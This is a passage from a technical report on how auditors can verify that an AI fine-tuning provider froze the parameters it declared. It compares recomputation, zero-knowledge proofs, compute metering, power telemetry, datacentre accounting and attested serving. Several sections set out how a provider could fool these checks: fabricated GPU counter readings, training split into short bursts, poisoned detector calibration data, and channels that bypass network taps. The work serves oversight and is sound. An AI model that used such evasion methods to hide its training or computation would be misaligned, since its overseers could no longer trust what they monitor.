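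Later work has made training repeatable on one type of GPU. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that choosing deterministic versions of each operation makes training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100s repeatable bit for bit, and adds 1.6 to 8.2 percent to the training time. Most of the added time comes from the backward pass through attention, the part of the model that relates tokens to each other. That operation alone takes 23 to 82 percent longer in deterministic mode, and the slowdown grows with the length of the text. They cite a newer scheduling method, DASH, that runs 1.28 times as fast as the usual deterministic mode.

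Some ways of splitting a model across GPUs remain difficult. When several GPUs share the work of a single matrix, the deterministic settings cut the communication speed between them by 64 to 89 percent. The running example avoids this problem because it fits on one GPU.

An auditor with the same type of GPU and the same software could then repeat the whole job and compare one hash at the end, without a grid or a threshold. The auditor would have to do this somewhere the provider trusts with its weights. Hardware faults could occasionally cause a mismatch, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At those rates, a job of 100 GPU-hours would have at most about a 1 percent chance of an error.

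### How a zero-knowledge proof of training works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that the provider did the training correctly without the auditor recomputing anything or trusting a TEE. It covers the calculation that changed the weights, which the drift proofs described earlier do not.

Before training starts, the provider commits to the base weights, the training data, the settings and the adapter's starting values. For every step, it then has to prove that

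- the batch came from the committed data;
- the forward pass gives the stated loss;
- the backward pass gives the stated gradients;
- the optimizer turns those gradients into the next set of weights.

Most of the calculation is matrix multiplication, which takes much less computation to check than to do. Suppose the provider claims that A × B = C, where all three are 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. Working out the product takes about 69 billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of numbers r and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r, which takes about 50 million. If C is wrong, the two results almost always differ. Proof systems use a related method, the sumcheck protocol, in which the matrices stay hidden.

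Some operations in a language model don't reduce to addition and multiplication. For these, the provider can use a lookup table that lists every permitted input with its correct output, and prove that each pair it used appears in the table. *VeriLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026) uses tables of 65,536 entries. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, needs a wider range than one table can cover, so the system splits each input into five digits and looks each one up separately.

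The proofs must also show that each step starts with the weights the previous step produced. Otherwise, the provider could prove a thousand correct but unrelated steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a chain in which each step's proof includes a hash of the state before and after the step. The software then combines the proofs in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one short proof covers the whole job.

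The paper defines these hashes in two incompatible ways, as a hash of the current weights and as a hash of the previous hash together with the latest update. Under the second definition, hashing the finished model would not give the last value in the chain, so a provider would need to publish a separate hash of the finished weights and prove that it belongs to the same model.

### Proving a slightly different calculation

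Most proof systems work with whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic is exact, so the software has to convert the model's fractions to whole numbers. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* uses 14 binary digits after the point by default, which means the software multiplies 0.3 by 16,384 and rounds the result to 4,915. The proof covers this fixed-point calculation, not the one a GPU would normally do.

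The provider has to release the weights that the fixed-point calculation produced, which can make the model slightly worse. In the paper's tests, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 2 to 3 percent.

Inside the proof, the system also checks that the hash of the frozen weights equals a public commitment. If it hashes the converted weights, rounding can hide small changes, as it can in drift proofs. The rounding step here is about 0.00006.

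Freezing reduces the computation needed for a training proof because the frozen weights have no updates to prove. However, the proof still has to cover the forward pass through the frozen blocks, because their output is the input to the trainable ones. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* estimates that the work per step grows with the number of trainable weights and the size of the attention calculation. This estimate leaves out multiplication by the frozen matrices, which is a large part of the forward pass in a big model.

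In the running example, the lower 24 blocks give the same output for a given text in every epoch, so the provider could save some of this work by proving that output once and reusing the proof in later epochs.

### What researchers have run and what they have projected

The three proposals differ in how much their authors have built.

| Work | Training covered | Model size | Proving time | Basis |
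|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | LoRA, one batch with one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122–249 s, plus 156–554 s for commitments | Measured on one A100 GPU |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | LoRA, a chain of steps | Not given in its test set-up | 16.8–31.2 s per step | Reported as measured |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Pre-training, selected steps | 405 billion | About 7 hours per step on 1,024 GPUs | Calculated from their estimates |

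Liao and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that proofs can handle language models of a realistic size. They tested six models and published their code, and the auditor's check took less than four seconds each time. They describe proving as about three orders of magnitude slower than ordinary training, but their figures for the 3-billion-parameter model show a smaller slowdown. Proving took 122 seconds and ordinary training took 0.89, which makes proving about 137 times slower, or about 312 times with the commitments included.

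The measurements cover only one training example. If each of the running example's 3,200 steps used 16 training examples, the job would process 51,200. At 122 to 249 seconds each, a single GPU would need between 72 and 148 days to prove an adapter job of that size, not counting commitments. The provider could divide the work among many GPUs, and it could in principle reuse the commitment to the base weights because they stay frozen. The protocol also leaves gaps in the declared-run claim. It doesn't prove how each batch was drawn from the training data, and it uses a simpler update rule than AdamW.

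*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* covers more of what an auditor would want. Its scheme commits to a file that states the settings and which parts are frozen, supports AdamW, and can derive each batch from a public random seed so the auditor knows which examples were used at each step. The paper reports that altered learning rates and optimizer settings made the proof fail. Combining the proofs of 10,000 steps took 8.7 minutes on four GPUs, and a laptop verified the final 4.1 MB proof in under 0.2 seconds.

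These results are hard to assess because the description of the experiments doesn't name the base model or give its size. With the default batch of 64 examples, 16.8 seconds per step would mean proving each example more than 400 times as fast as Liao and colleagues did with their smallest model, though on two to four GPUs instead of one. A much smaller model or a proof that leaves out the frozen layers might explain the difference. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It describes an epoch as 10,000 steps, but its larger training set has 200,000 examples, which is about 3,100 steps at that batch size. A provider should not plan a service around these times until someone reproduces them on a named model.

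Both systems are built for adapters, while the running example trains every weight in the top 8 blocks. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes an extension in which a mask selects some of the original weights for training and a hash fixes the rest. This is close to the running example's policy, but the paper presents it as exploratory and says proving full fine-tuning still takes a lot of computation.

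### The proposal for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the 16-bit and 32-bit calculation that the GPU performed, including its rounding. They therefore can't use the shortcut for checking matrix products, because A × (B × r) and C × r round differently even when C is correct. Their proof system would instead recompute 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each large matrix product. If at least 1 percent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about 1 in 10²⁰.

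The provider would hash selected activations at every step of the run but prove only the steps that an auditor challenges. This would keep the estimated extra cost of training between 2 and 10 percent, compared with an earlier estimate that proofs would make training about 500,000 times more expensive. But sampling could miss a switch of weights at one unchallenged step, as it could in AFTUNE, or a change to a handful of entries in a matrix with millions.

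The repeatability overhead is the best-supported part of the proposal. The proving times are estimates, and the authors say nobody has yet produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a full language model in the GPU's own number formats. They call this the riskiest of 13 open problems. Their first target is a model with one million parameters, because a failure there would force them to redesign the protocol. They expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months.

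The design would also be somewhat weaker if a provider used it for fine-tuning. It relies on outside devices to stop a provider from inventing a consistent record of a run that never happened. These devices hash the traffic between machines, but they can't record traffic between GPUs inside one machine. A job on a single GPU, like the running example, would send no training traffic between machines for them to hash.

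Until full proofs take less computation, a provider could prove only a sample of the training steps. Liao and colleagues describe an earlier system, VeriML, in which the provider commits to every intermediate state and then supplies zero-knowledge proofs for randomly chosen steps. VeriML worked only for simple models. At the speeds Liao and colleagues measured, proving ten single-example steps of an adapter job would take 20 to 42 minutes on one GPU, plus the time for commitments. The auditor would no longer have to trust a TEE, but would be just as likely to miss a single false step.

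## What compute metering shows about a single job

Compute metering, which records how much computation a job used, relies mostly on records that already exist, while re-computation and cryptographic proofs need records that an ordinary training job doesn't produce. Training the top 8 blocks of the running example takes about half as much computation as training all 32, so a provider that kept to its policy should have used less GPU time. An auditor can check this without seeing the weights, the data or the code. The method's weakness is that very different jobs can use the same amount of GPU time.

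### What a cloud company already records

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) used privacy policies and interviews with commercial cloud companies to study what these companies could tell a regulator about the workloads on their machines. The "renter" in this table is whoever rents the machines. For a fine-tuning service, that is the provider.

| Type of record | Examples | Already collected? | Can the renter distort it? |
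|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type and number of GPUs, hours of use | Yes | Hardly |
| Cluster | Power use, network traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine | How busy the GPU's cores and memory are | By some companies | Yes, probably at a cost in speed |
| Workload | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The list of frozen parameters belongs in the last row because it is a setting in the training code. Heim and colleagues conclude that a cloud company can't check such details without reading the renter's code or data, although confidential computing may change that. An auditor who has only the information in the first three rows must infer from side effects whether the parameters were frozen.

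A provider that rents its GPUs gets its bill from a company with no obvious reason to falsify it, while one that owns its data centre keeps the records itself. NVIDIA's normal confidential mode turns off the GPU's performance counters, but the hours of use and the machine's power draw can still be measured.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one calculation such as a multiplication or addition. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to estimate how many FLOP a training run took.

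The hardware-based estimate is

number of GPUs × peak speed × time × utilisation

where utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the job achieved. Language-model training typically reaches 20 to 60 percent. An H100's peak is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers, so a job at 40 percent utilisation runs at 4 × 10¹⁴.

The parameter-based estimate is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

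The simple formula for training compute leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a detailed count gives 4.06 × 10²⁵.

The two methods usually agree reasonably well. Across 23 models whose developers published the necessary details, Erben and colleagues found that the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. They also cite earlier work in which the gap reached a factor of two when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. They suggest that a regulator treat a more than tenfold gap as evidence of non-compliance. That margin may suit a rule about very large training runs, but it is too wide to check the running example's freeze, which only halves the compute.

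Cloud records support only the hardware-based estimate, which is an upper bound. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical figure, based on the hardware a renter had access to, from an empirical one, based on measurements such as core utilisation. The theoretical figure includes time when the GPUs were idle or doing other work. The empirical figure is closer, but may include operations unrelated to the job. Erben and colleagues add that utilisation can't be measured separately for two processes that share a GPU, so a provider that trains several customers' models on one GPU can't give an exact figure for each.

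They also warn that comparing the two estimates can't detect a fraudulent report, because the provider supplies the inputs to both. A provider that secretly trained all 32 blocks could claim low utilisation to explain the extra hours. A bill from an outside cloud company would establish the hours, but the provider would still be the only source for the utilisation figure unless the cloud company had measured it.

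### How freezing changes the computation

The 6 in the parameter-based formula comes from three pieces of work, each costing about 2 FLOP per parameter per token:

- In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition.
- In the backward pass, the software calculates activation gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a layer's inputs changed. The layer below needs these to calculate its own gradients.
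- The software also calculates weight gradients, which the optimizer uses to update the weights.

The optimizer's own work is small by comparison, because it happens once per step and each step in the running example covers 31,250 tokens.

A frozen block needs no weight gradients, and it needs activation gradients only if something below it is trainable. The lower 24 blocks of the running example therefore need only the forward pass. With LoRA on every block, however, the backward pass has to reach the adapter in block 1, so it goes through all the frozen weights above it.

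For 8 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, the totals are:

- Full fine-tuning: 6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- Lower 24 blocks frozen: 2 × 6 billion × 100 million for the frozen blocks, plus 6 × 2 billion × 100 million for the others, which makes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- LoRA on all blocks: 4 × 8 billion × 100 million = 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, plus about one percent for a small adapter.

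Erben and colleagues' guidance counts 4 FLOP for every frozen parameter. This is correct for LoRA on all blocks, but for the running example it gives 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, 50% more than the job needs. A regulator who applied it would think an honest provider had under-reported its compute by a third. The formula would be correct if the provider had frozen the upper 24 blocks and trained the lower 8.

Freezing also reduces the memory a job needs. The table uses the same assumptions as the earlier H100 memory estimate: 16 bytes for each trainable weight under the Adam optimizer and 2 bytes for each frozen one. It leaves out activations, the intermediate results that the software stores for the backward pass. Freezing the lower blocks reduces activation memory too, because the software can discard each block's activations as soon as the next block has used them.

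| Job | FLOP | GPU-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | Memory before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.8 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 | 128 GB |
| Lower 24 blocks frozen | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 | 44 GB |
| LoRA on all blocks | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 2.2 | About 17 GB |

Measured times follow these predictions only roughly. By this arithmetic, LoRA should take a third less time than full fine-tuning. *FedQuad* (2025) reports a similar saving for RoBERTa-large, an older language model, with the time per batch falling 30.2 percent, from 1,002 to about 699 milliseconds. But *LoRAFusion* (2025) found that adapters can take more time than their small amount of arithmetic suggests, because the GPU has to move a lot of data to run them. In its test of a 4,096 × 4,096 layer with a rank-16 adapter, the adapter's matrix multiplications took about 11 percent of the layer's running time in the forward pass and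 20 percent in the backward pass, and total memory traffic was about 2.64 times that of the frozen layer alone. An auditor who converted GPU-hours into FLOP at a fixed rate would overestimate the computation in such a job.

### Different jobs with the same bill

Suppose the provider declares four passes through 25 million tokens with the lower 24 blocks frozen, but actually trains all 32 blocks for two passes. Full fine-tuning on half the tokens takes 6 × 8 billion × 50 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, exactly what the declared job needs. If the provider also halves the batch size, the job still takes 3,200 steps of about 1.9 seconds each, so both the total compute and the step timing would look consistent with the declaration.

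The next table gives the compute for several jobs an auditor might want to tell apart. All use 100 million tokens unless stated otherwise. The policy bans adapters on the lower blocks.

| Job | FLOP | Follows the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Top 8 blocks trained, output of block 24 stored and reused | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | Yes |
| Top 8 blocks trained | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | Yes |
| All blocks trained, 50 million tokens | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | No |
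| Top 9 blocks trained | 2.5 × 10¹⁸ | No |
| Top 8 blocks trained, activations recomputed | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | Yes |
| Blocks 17 to 24 trained, the rest frozen | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | No |
| LoRA on all blocks | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | No |
| Top 8 blocks and block 1 trained | 3.7 × 10¹⁸ | No |

The first row applies if the provider makes four passes through the same 25 million tokens but calculates the output of block 24 only in the first pass, which saves three quarters of the work in the lower blocks.

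Training software often saves memory by discarding most activations during the forward pass and recomputing them when the backward pass needs them. This takes up to 2 more FLOP per parameter per token in the layers the backward pass reaches. Recomputation raises full fine-tuning to 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and LoRA on all blocks to 4.8 × 10¹⁸, the same as full fine-tuning without recomputation.

Accounting rules differ on whether to count this extra work. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that developers should count all the compute they actually use, because exemptions create loopholes, but they report that guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, leave this work out. Two honest providers following different rules could therefore report compute figures that differ by half for the same LoRA job.

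The table also shows that metering is better at detecting breaches near the bottom of the model. A bug that leaves block 24 trainable raises the compute by only about 4 percent, while one that leaves block 1 trainable raises it by about half, because the backward pass has to run all the way down. Even when metering detects a breach, the auditor would learn only that the job used more compute than expected, not which block had changed.

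GPU-hours are more ambiguous than FLOP. At 20 to 60 percent utilisation, the declared job would take between 1.1 and 3.3 hours on one H100, and full fine-tuning would take between 2.2 and 6.7 hours, so a three-hour job could be either. Halving the number of bits used for arithmetic also typically doubles a GPU's peak speed, so full fine-tuning in 8-bit could take about as long as the declared job in 16-bit.

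Memory readings don't settle the question either. Full fine-tuning normally needs 128 GB, more than an 80 GB H100 can hold, so a job that ran on one such GPU can't have trained all 32 blocks in the standard way. But the provider could use plain SGD, the optimizer in most of Jin and colleagues' tests. With 16-bit weights and gradients and no optimizer state, full fine-tuning would need only 32 GB before activations, less than the declared job needs with Adam. The provider could also move the optimizer state to CPU memory.

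### What a mismatch can still expose

Cloud records give an upper bound on compute, so they are most useful when that bound is too low for the declared job. An H100 running at its full 16-bit peak would need 40 minutes for the declared job's 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 25 minutes if it reused the output of block 24. If the cloud company billed the provider for one H100 for 17 minutes, the provider can't have done the declared job on that GPU in 16-bit arithmetic. A provider running at 40 percent utilisation would take about 17 minutes if it did only a sixth of the work, as in Jin and colleagues' example of skipped epochs and samples.

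The same reasoning can sometimes rule out full fine-tuning. Training all 32 blocks on 100 million tokens would take at least 80 minutes on one H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, so a 75-minute job can't have done so. But the provider would need a utilisation above 50 percent, near the top of the usual range, to finish the declared job in 75 minutes. The auditor would also need separate evidence that the job used all 100 million tokens. The customer's invoice isn't enough, since it records only how many tokens the provider charged for.

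Higher compute use than expected can reveal extra work. A provider that trained all 32 blocks and restored the lower 24 before saving would pass a hash comparison but use twice the expected compute. If it secretly trained the top 8 blocks alongside altered lower blocks and ran an honest job for the record, the two jobs together would use 7.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, three times the expected amount. Metering would reveal the second job only if both ran on machines covered by the records. Finding jobs on other machines is a separate problem.

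Comparing a job with reference runs would remove much of the uncertainty. The auditor could ask the provider to run a hundred steps of the declared job on the same type of GPU, once with the lower blocks frozen and once with every block trainable. At 40 percent utilisation, each step would take about 1.9 seconds in the first run and 3.8 seconds in the second. The auditor could then compare the real job's time per step with both, without guessing the utilisation or arguing about recomputation. The comparison is fair only if the real job used the same software and batch size as the reference runs. A cloud company's bill can confirm the hardware but not those settings.

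A mismatch can also have an innocent cause. The provider may have resumed an interrupted job from an old checkpoint, tested the model between epochs, or had a faulty GPU. An unexplained doubling is still a good reason to choose that job for recomputation, which can show whether the recorded training steps are genuine.

### Whether telemetry can recognise a freeze

Total compute is one number per job, but telemetry (readings taken continuously while the job runs) could in principle show how the computation was divided within each step. In the running example, the forward pass takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. The backward pass takes 0.8 × 10¹⁸ with the lower blocks frozen, 1.6 × 10¹⁸ with LoRA on all blocks and 3.2 × 10¹⁸ with full fine-tuning. If both passes run at the same speed, the backward pass should take half as long as the forward pass under the freeze and twice as long under full fine-tuning.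 Training on fewer tokens wouldn't change these ratios. The optimizer would also update a quarter as many weights under the freeze as under full fine-tuning.

No one appears to have published a test of whether telemetry can distinguish fine-tuning with frozen blocks from full fine-tuning. Researchers have concentrated on distinguishing training from other workloads.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took one reading per second from nine of the counters built into NVIDIA GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy. The data included 42 LoRA fine-tuning runs, but the classifier put these in the same category as full training. One reading per second would also be too slow to time the passes within a 1.9-second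 step.

They attribute much of the signal to energy, because full fine-tuning takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model. By the arithmetic above, that ratio falls to two for LoRA on all blocks and to one and a half for the running example, so freezing makes training look more like ordinary use of the model. LoRA mixed with ordinary use was the hardest disguise for their classifier to detect. It caught less than half of these cases when its training data didn't include that disguise.

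In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a much faster sensor. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 and took 10 million readings per second in five-second recordings. They tested 17 models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. The optimizer update was the clearest sign of training, and it was shorter with LoRA because LoRA updates fewer weights.

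Again, the researchers did not use their classifier to separate LoRA from full fine-tuning, but they published 170 recordings of each, so someone could test this without new experiments. Testing the running example would require new recordings, because none of their training set-ups froze the lower blocks and trained the upper ones.

*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) comes closest to a direct comparison, with power traces of Gemma 3 4B under full fine-tuning, LoRA and QLoRA (LoRA on a quantised base model). Saving a checkpoint took less time with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, and even less with QLoRA, probably because an adapter is a much smaller file than a full model. If so, the difference would shrink or disappear for a provider that freezes the lower blocks but saves all 32 each time.

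Metering a whole building's power is unlikely to reveal whether a fine-tuning job froze particular parameters. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding one dominant training run in a facility's power use. In simulations, it detected at least 96 percent of runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Fine-tuning appears in those simulations only as background, with each job drawing just over 1 percent of the workload's peak power. The method also looks for the regular drop in power when GPUs stop computing to exchange results, which doesn't happen in a job that fits on one GPU.

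Even if a sensor could time every pass, the provider would have reasons to mislead the auditor. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that the operator's software reads the built-in counters, so an operator could invent readings or replay those from a permitted job. An external probe avoids this problem, but the auditor needs physical access to the machine and a way to stop anyone from tampering with the probe.

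The provider could also train all 32 blocks on a quarter of the tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and run another 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP of forward passes whose results it discards. The total compute and the ratio of forward to backward work would both match the declared job. The optimizer updates might still reveal the extra trained blocks, since each update would cover four times as many weights, but the provider could make fewer updates.

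## Unreported jobs and the model actually served

Even if the provider proves everything about Tuesday's job, it may have trained all 32 blocks in a second VM that night. Gloria Z explains that an attestation report establishes the state one TEE started in. The operator can start as many other environments as its hardware allows, with or without attestation.

To support the completeness claim, the provider has to account for its machines as well as its jobs. To support the served-model claim, it has to connect the verified job to the answers customers receive.

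### Matching declared work to total capacity

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for everything that known data centres did, and making sure that nobody has a hidden one. The first task needs an inventory of chips. For the second, the paper suggests inspections, suppliers' records, satellite images and financial audits. These methods suit rules about thousands of chips running for months, the paper's subject. They would not find the single H100 that could finish the running example's job in 1.7 hours. The provider could keep it in an office or rent it from another cloud company. In practice, the completeness claim covers only the machines in the inventory.

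Within a known data centre, the auditor can compare the hours that the GPUs were active with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

accounted-for GPU-hours = declared FLOP / (peak FLOP per GPU-hour × utilisation)

If the GPUs were active for longer than the reported jobs account for, the provider has to explain the difference. The utilisation figure is hard to choose, since Baker and colleagues say it can be anything from below 1 percent to around 90 percent. They suggest assuming a high but achievable value, so that a provider can't hide extra work by claiming inefficiency. Even a small error can leave room for many unreported jobs. In one day, 10,000 GPUs supply 240,000 GPU-hours. If the auditor assumes 40 percent utilisation and the provider achieves 41, about 5,900 of those hours are available for other work, enough for about 3,500 jobs like the running example.

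The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the chips' power draw. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, memory traffic, clock speed and cooling. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's finding that throughput varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day during Llama 3's training. They list modelling workloads and designing suitable sensors as open research problems.

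### What a 1 percent gap allows

Suppose these methods improve until only 1 percent of a cluster's computing remains unexplained. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, can do 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, so the unexplained part is 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. In principle, that is enough to complete the running example's 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in 24 seconds, or a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 10⁷ seconds (about 116 days).

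| Unexplained share | Time for the running example | Time for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 seconds | 12 days |
| 1% | 24 seconds | 116 days |
| 0.1% | 4 minutes | 3.2 years |
| 0.01% (one GPU) | 40 minutes | 32 years |

No real job would reach these speeds, because they assume full utilisation and a perfect division of the work. More realistically, the 1 percent would be 100 GPUs that each finish a job in 1.7 hours. Together they could run about 1,440 unreported jobs a day.

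A 1 percent gap may be tolerable in an agreement about large training runs, since a cheater would have to keep up the deception for months. But accounting designed for those runs can't rule out small unreported fine-tuning jobs. To notice a single job in the cluster's daily total, the auditor would have to account for all but three millionths of that total. Auditing a smaller group of machines makes the job easier to notice, but even on one machine with eight GPUs, its 1.7 GPU-hours are less than 1 percent of the day's 192.

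### Monitoring each machine

An auditor could check what each machine does from hour to hour instead of relying on totals. One way is to attest the whole machine. The hardware would measure the host software that starts VMs, and that software would log every VM it started. The auditor would match the log to the declared jobs and ask about any hours it didn't cover, in case the provider had restarted the machine with different software. This would be a new use for confidential computing, which normally treats the host as untrusted. Baker and colleagues discuss chips that log their own activity and chips that run only compliant work. They warn that both have unsolved technical problems and that insecure chips may need replacing.

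Power sensors have better experimental support. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours in which the GPU idled, answered requests or trained a small 168-million-parameter model. Kimpson fitted a detector using only the work the operator had declared, which was idling and answering requests, so it needs no examples of cheating. The detector scores each five-second window by how much it differs from the declared work, and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows exceed a threshold.

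On the test day, the GPU trained in bursts of 5.1 to 240 seconds between declared requests. The detector caught all 188 bursts, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. It is far more sensitive than accounting by totals. The running example's job would take 1.7 hours on one GPU, but a provider could break it into bursts shorter than any in the test. Kimpson did not test an operator who adapts to the detector.

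The larger problem for a company that sells fine-tuning is that training is one of its declared activities. When Kimpson added training to the recordings that the detector learned from, the detector began to miss hidden training. A provider could get around this by using separate machines for training and for serving customers. The detector could then monitor the machines that serve customers, where any training would be suspicious. On the training machines, the auditor would still need attestation or recomputation to check each job.

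The recordings of declared work are also open to attack. Kimpson used one set to fit the detector and another to set the alarm threshold. In a test where training and inference shared the GPU without pauses, adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes in the second set raised the threshold enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the auditor would have no warning. Testing the detector on known training wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it still flagged over 99 percent of undisguised training.

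An honest mistake can have the same effect. In another test, the detector had learned only from recordings of requests being answered, but the recordings used to set its threshold also included idle time. Idle time differed so much from what the detector had learned that it raised the threshold, and the detector missed all 188 bursts. Testing the detector on known training would have exposed the mistake, since it flagged only 0.17 percent of that training.

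The classifiers described in the previous section learn from examples of training instead. Rahman and Tajdari tested theirs on 20 families of disguise, leaving each one out of the training data in turn. It caught 95.2 percent on average when the disguises didn't exploit knowledge of the classifier, but fell below 90 percent for five of the 20 families. Kimpson, Gargiulo and Kulp's main classifier caught only 48 to 88 percent of LoRA training diluted with other work. A second test for individual optimizer updates raised this to at least 98 percent. These classifiers detect training, which a fine-tuning service is allowed to do, so they too are most useful on machines reserved for answering requests.

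Even a low rate of false alarms is a burden across a large cluster. One alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour for 10,000 GPUs. A single alarm is weak evidence for the true rate, but the auditor would need a way to investigate each one with little effort.

### Network traffic, memory and random recomputation

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. It proposes enclosing groups of servers so that every connection in or out passes through a network tap. The tap hashes all the traffic and sends the hashes to the auditor, while the provider stores the traffic itself. Later, the auditor picks some hashes at random, and the provider supplies the data behind them to isolated computers in its own building. These computers re-run the work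 that supposedly produced the data.

Companies already use much of the equipment for other purposes. Deutsche Börse, for example, uses 60 devices to capture and time-stamp traffic on its exchange network. Researchers have also built a device that removes hidden messages from the timing and headers of network traffic. But nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya lists the security of the taps, their power supply and the exact mix of traffic in AI data centres as open questions.

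Training on a single GPU sends nothing through such a tap while it runs. The tap would record only the training file going in and the finished model coming out, which the provider could describe as something else. The provider could also try to bypass the tap, for example with radio signals. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold such channels below a few thousand bits per second than to eliminate them. This limit protects large models better than small adapters. At 1,000 bits per second, the 4 GB of weights in the running example's top 8 blocks would take about a year to send. A rank-16 adapter on two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices in each block is only 17 MB and would take 37 hours.

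The auditor could also test what a machine holds in memory by filling all the free memory with random data, then asking for randomly chosen pieces and timing the replies. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. If the replies arrive fast enough, the random data must be in the machine's memory, which leaves no room there for a hidden model.

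Cankaya knows of no demonstration that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's across a network, and early experiments with wiping memory are still in progress. Filling the memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes, and filling their disks would take hours, so the auditor couldn't do it constantly. A provider could run the whole job between two checks, and the next check would erase the result only if the provider hadn't moved it elsewhere.

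Random recomputation, described earlier for a single job, can also test whether a whole cluster's declared work is real. With 300 checks, an auditor has a 95 percent chance of detecting false records if they make up 1 percent of the total, whatever the size of the cluster. If they make up 0.1 percent, the auditor needs about 3,000 checks. But the running example's job is about three millionths of what 10,000 GPUs can compute in a day. If the provider disguised it as other work, the auditor would need about 1.1 million checks for the same chance of finding it. If the provider declared the GPU idle instead, there would be nothing to recompute, and the auditor could detect the lie only with a power sensor or a machine-wide log.

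Baker and colleagues also recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology. How well these work depends on how many people have to keep a training run secret. A large run needs a team, but one engineer could fine-tune a model alone.

### How customers can get a different model

A hidden job matters most when someone uses the model it produced. If the provider never releases the weights, customers can use that model only through the provider's servers, so checking those servers can expose the model even when every other method missed the job.

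It can also expose cheating that doesn't require a hidden job. Jin and colleagues point out that, besides swapping in a cheaper model, a provider could serve the untuned base model or return stored answers without running a model. In the running example, the provider could also attach another adapter to the lower blocks, or train the verified model further before serving it. The proof about the original job would still be valid in all these cases.

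### Attested serving

A provider can use attestation for serving in much the same way as for training, with serving software in the VM image instead of the training script.

1. When the VM starts, the software loads the model and any adapter, and stops if their hashes differ from those in the manifest that the training job signed.
2. It puts a hash of the model into the attestation report, next to the hash of its public key.
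3. The customer's software checks the report and encrypts its requests so that only this VM can read them.

Gloria Z describes services from Apple, WhatsApp, Google and Tinfoil that already follow a similar pattern. A user's software checks the server's attestation before opening an encrypted connection, and the companies publish logs or source code so that outsiders can check what the attested software does. They do this to prove that they can't read users' data, but the same check could identify the model if the attestation included a hash of the model's weights.

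The provider could still run other servers with other models, but the customer's software would not send requests to them. A customer who always makes this check therefore doesn't need an inventory of the provider's machines.

The attested software must either block adapters from loading after start-up or identify the adapter in use with every answer. It could also sign each answer together with hashes of the request and the model. The customer could then give the auditor this signed record to show which model produced the answer.

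Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large for a single TEE, though the running example's model is not.

### Linking successive versions

Customers often fine-tune a model again after the first job, so the served model may be the fifth or tenth version. The provider can link the versions by publishing a record for each one:

record n = H( model root ‖ policy ‖ job manifest ‖ record n − 1 )

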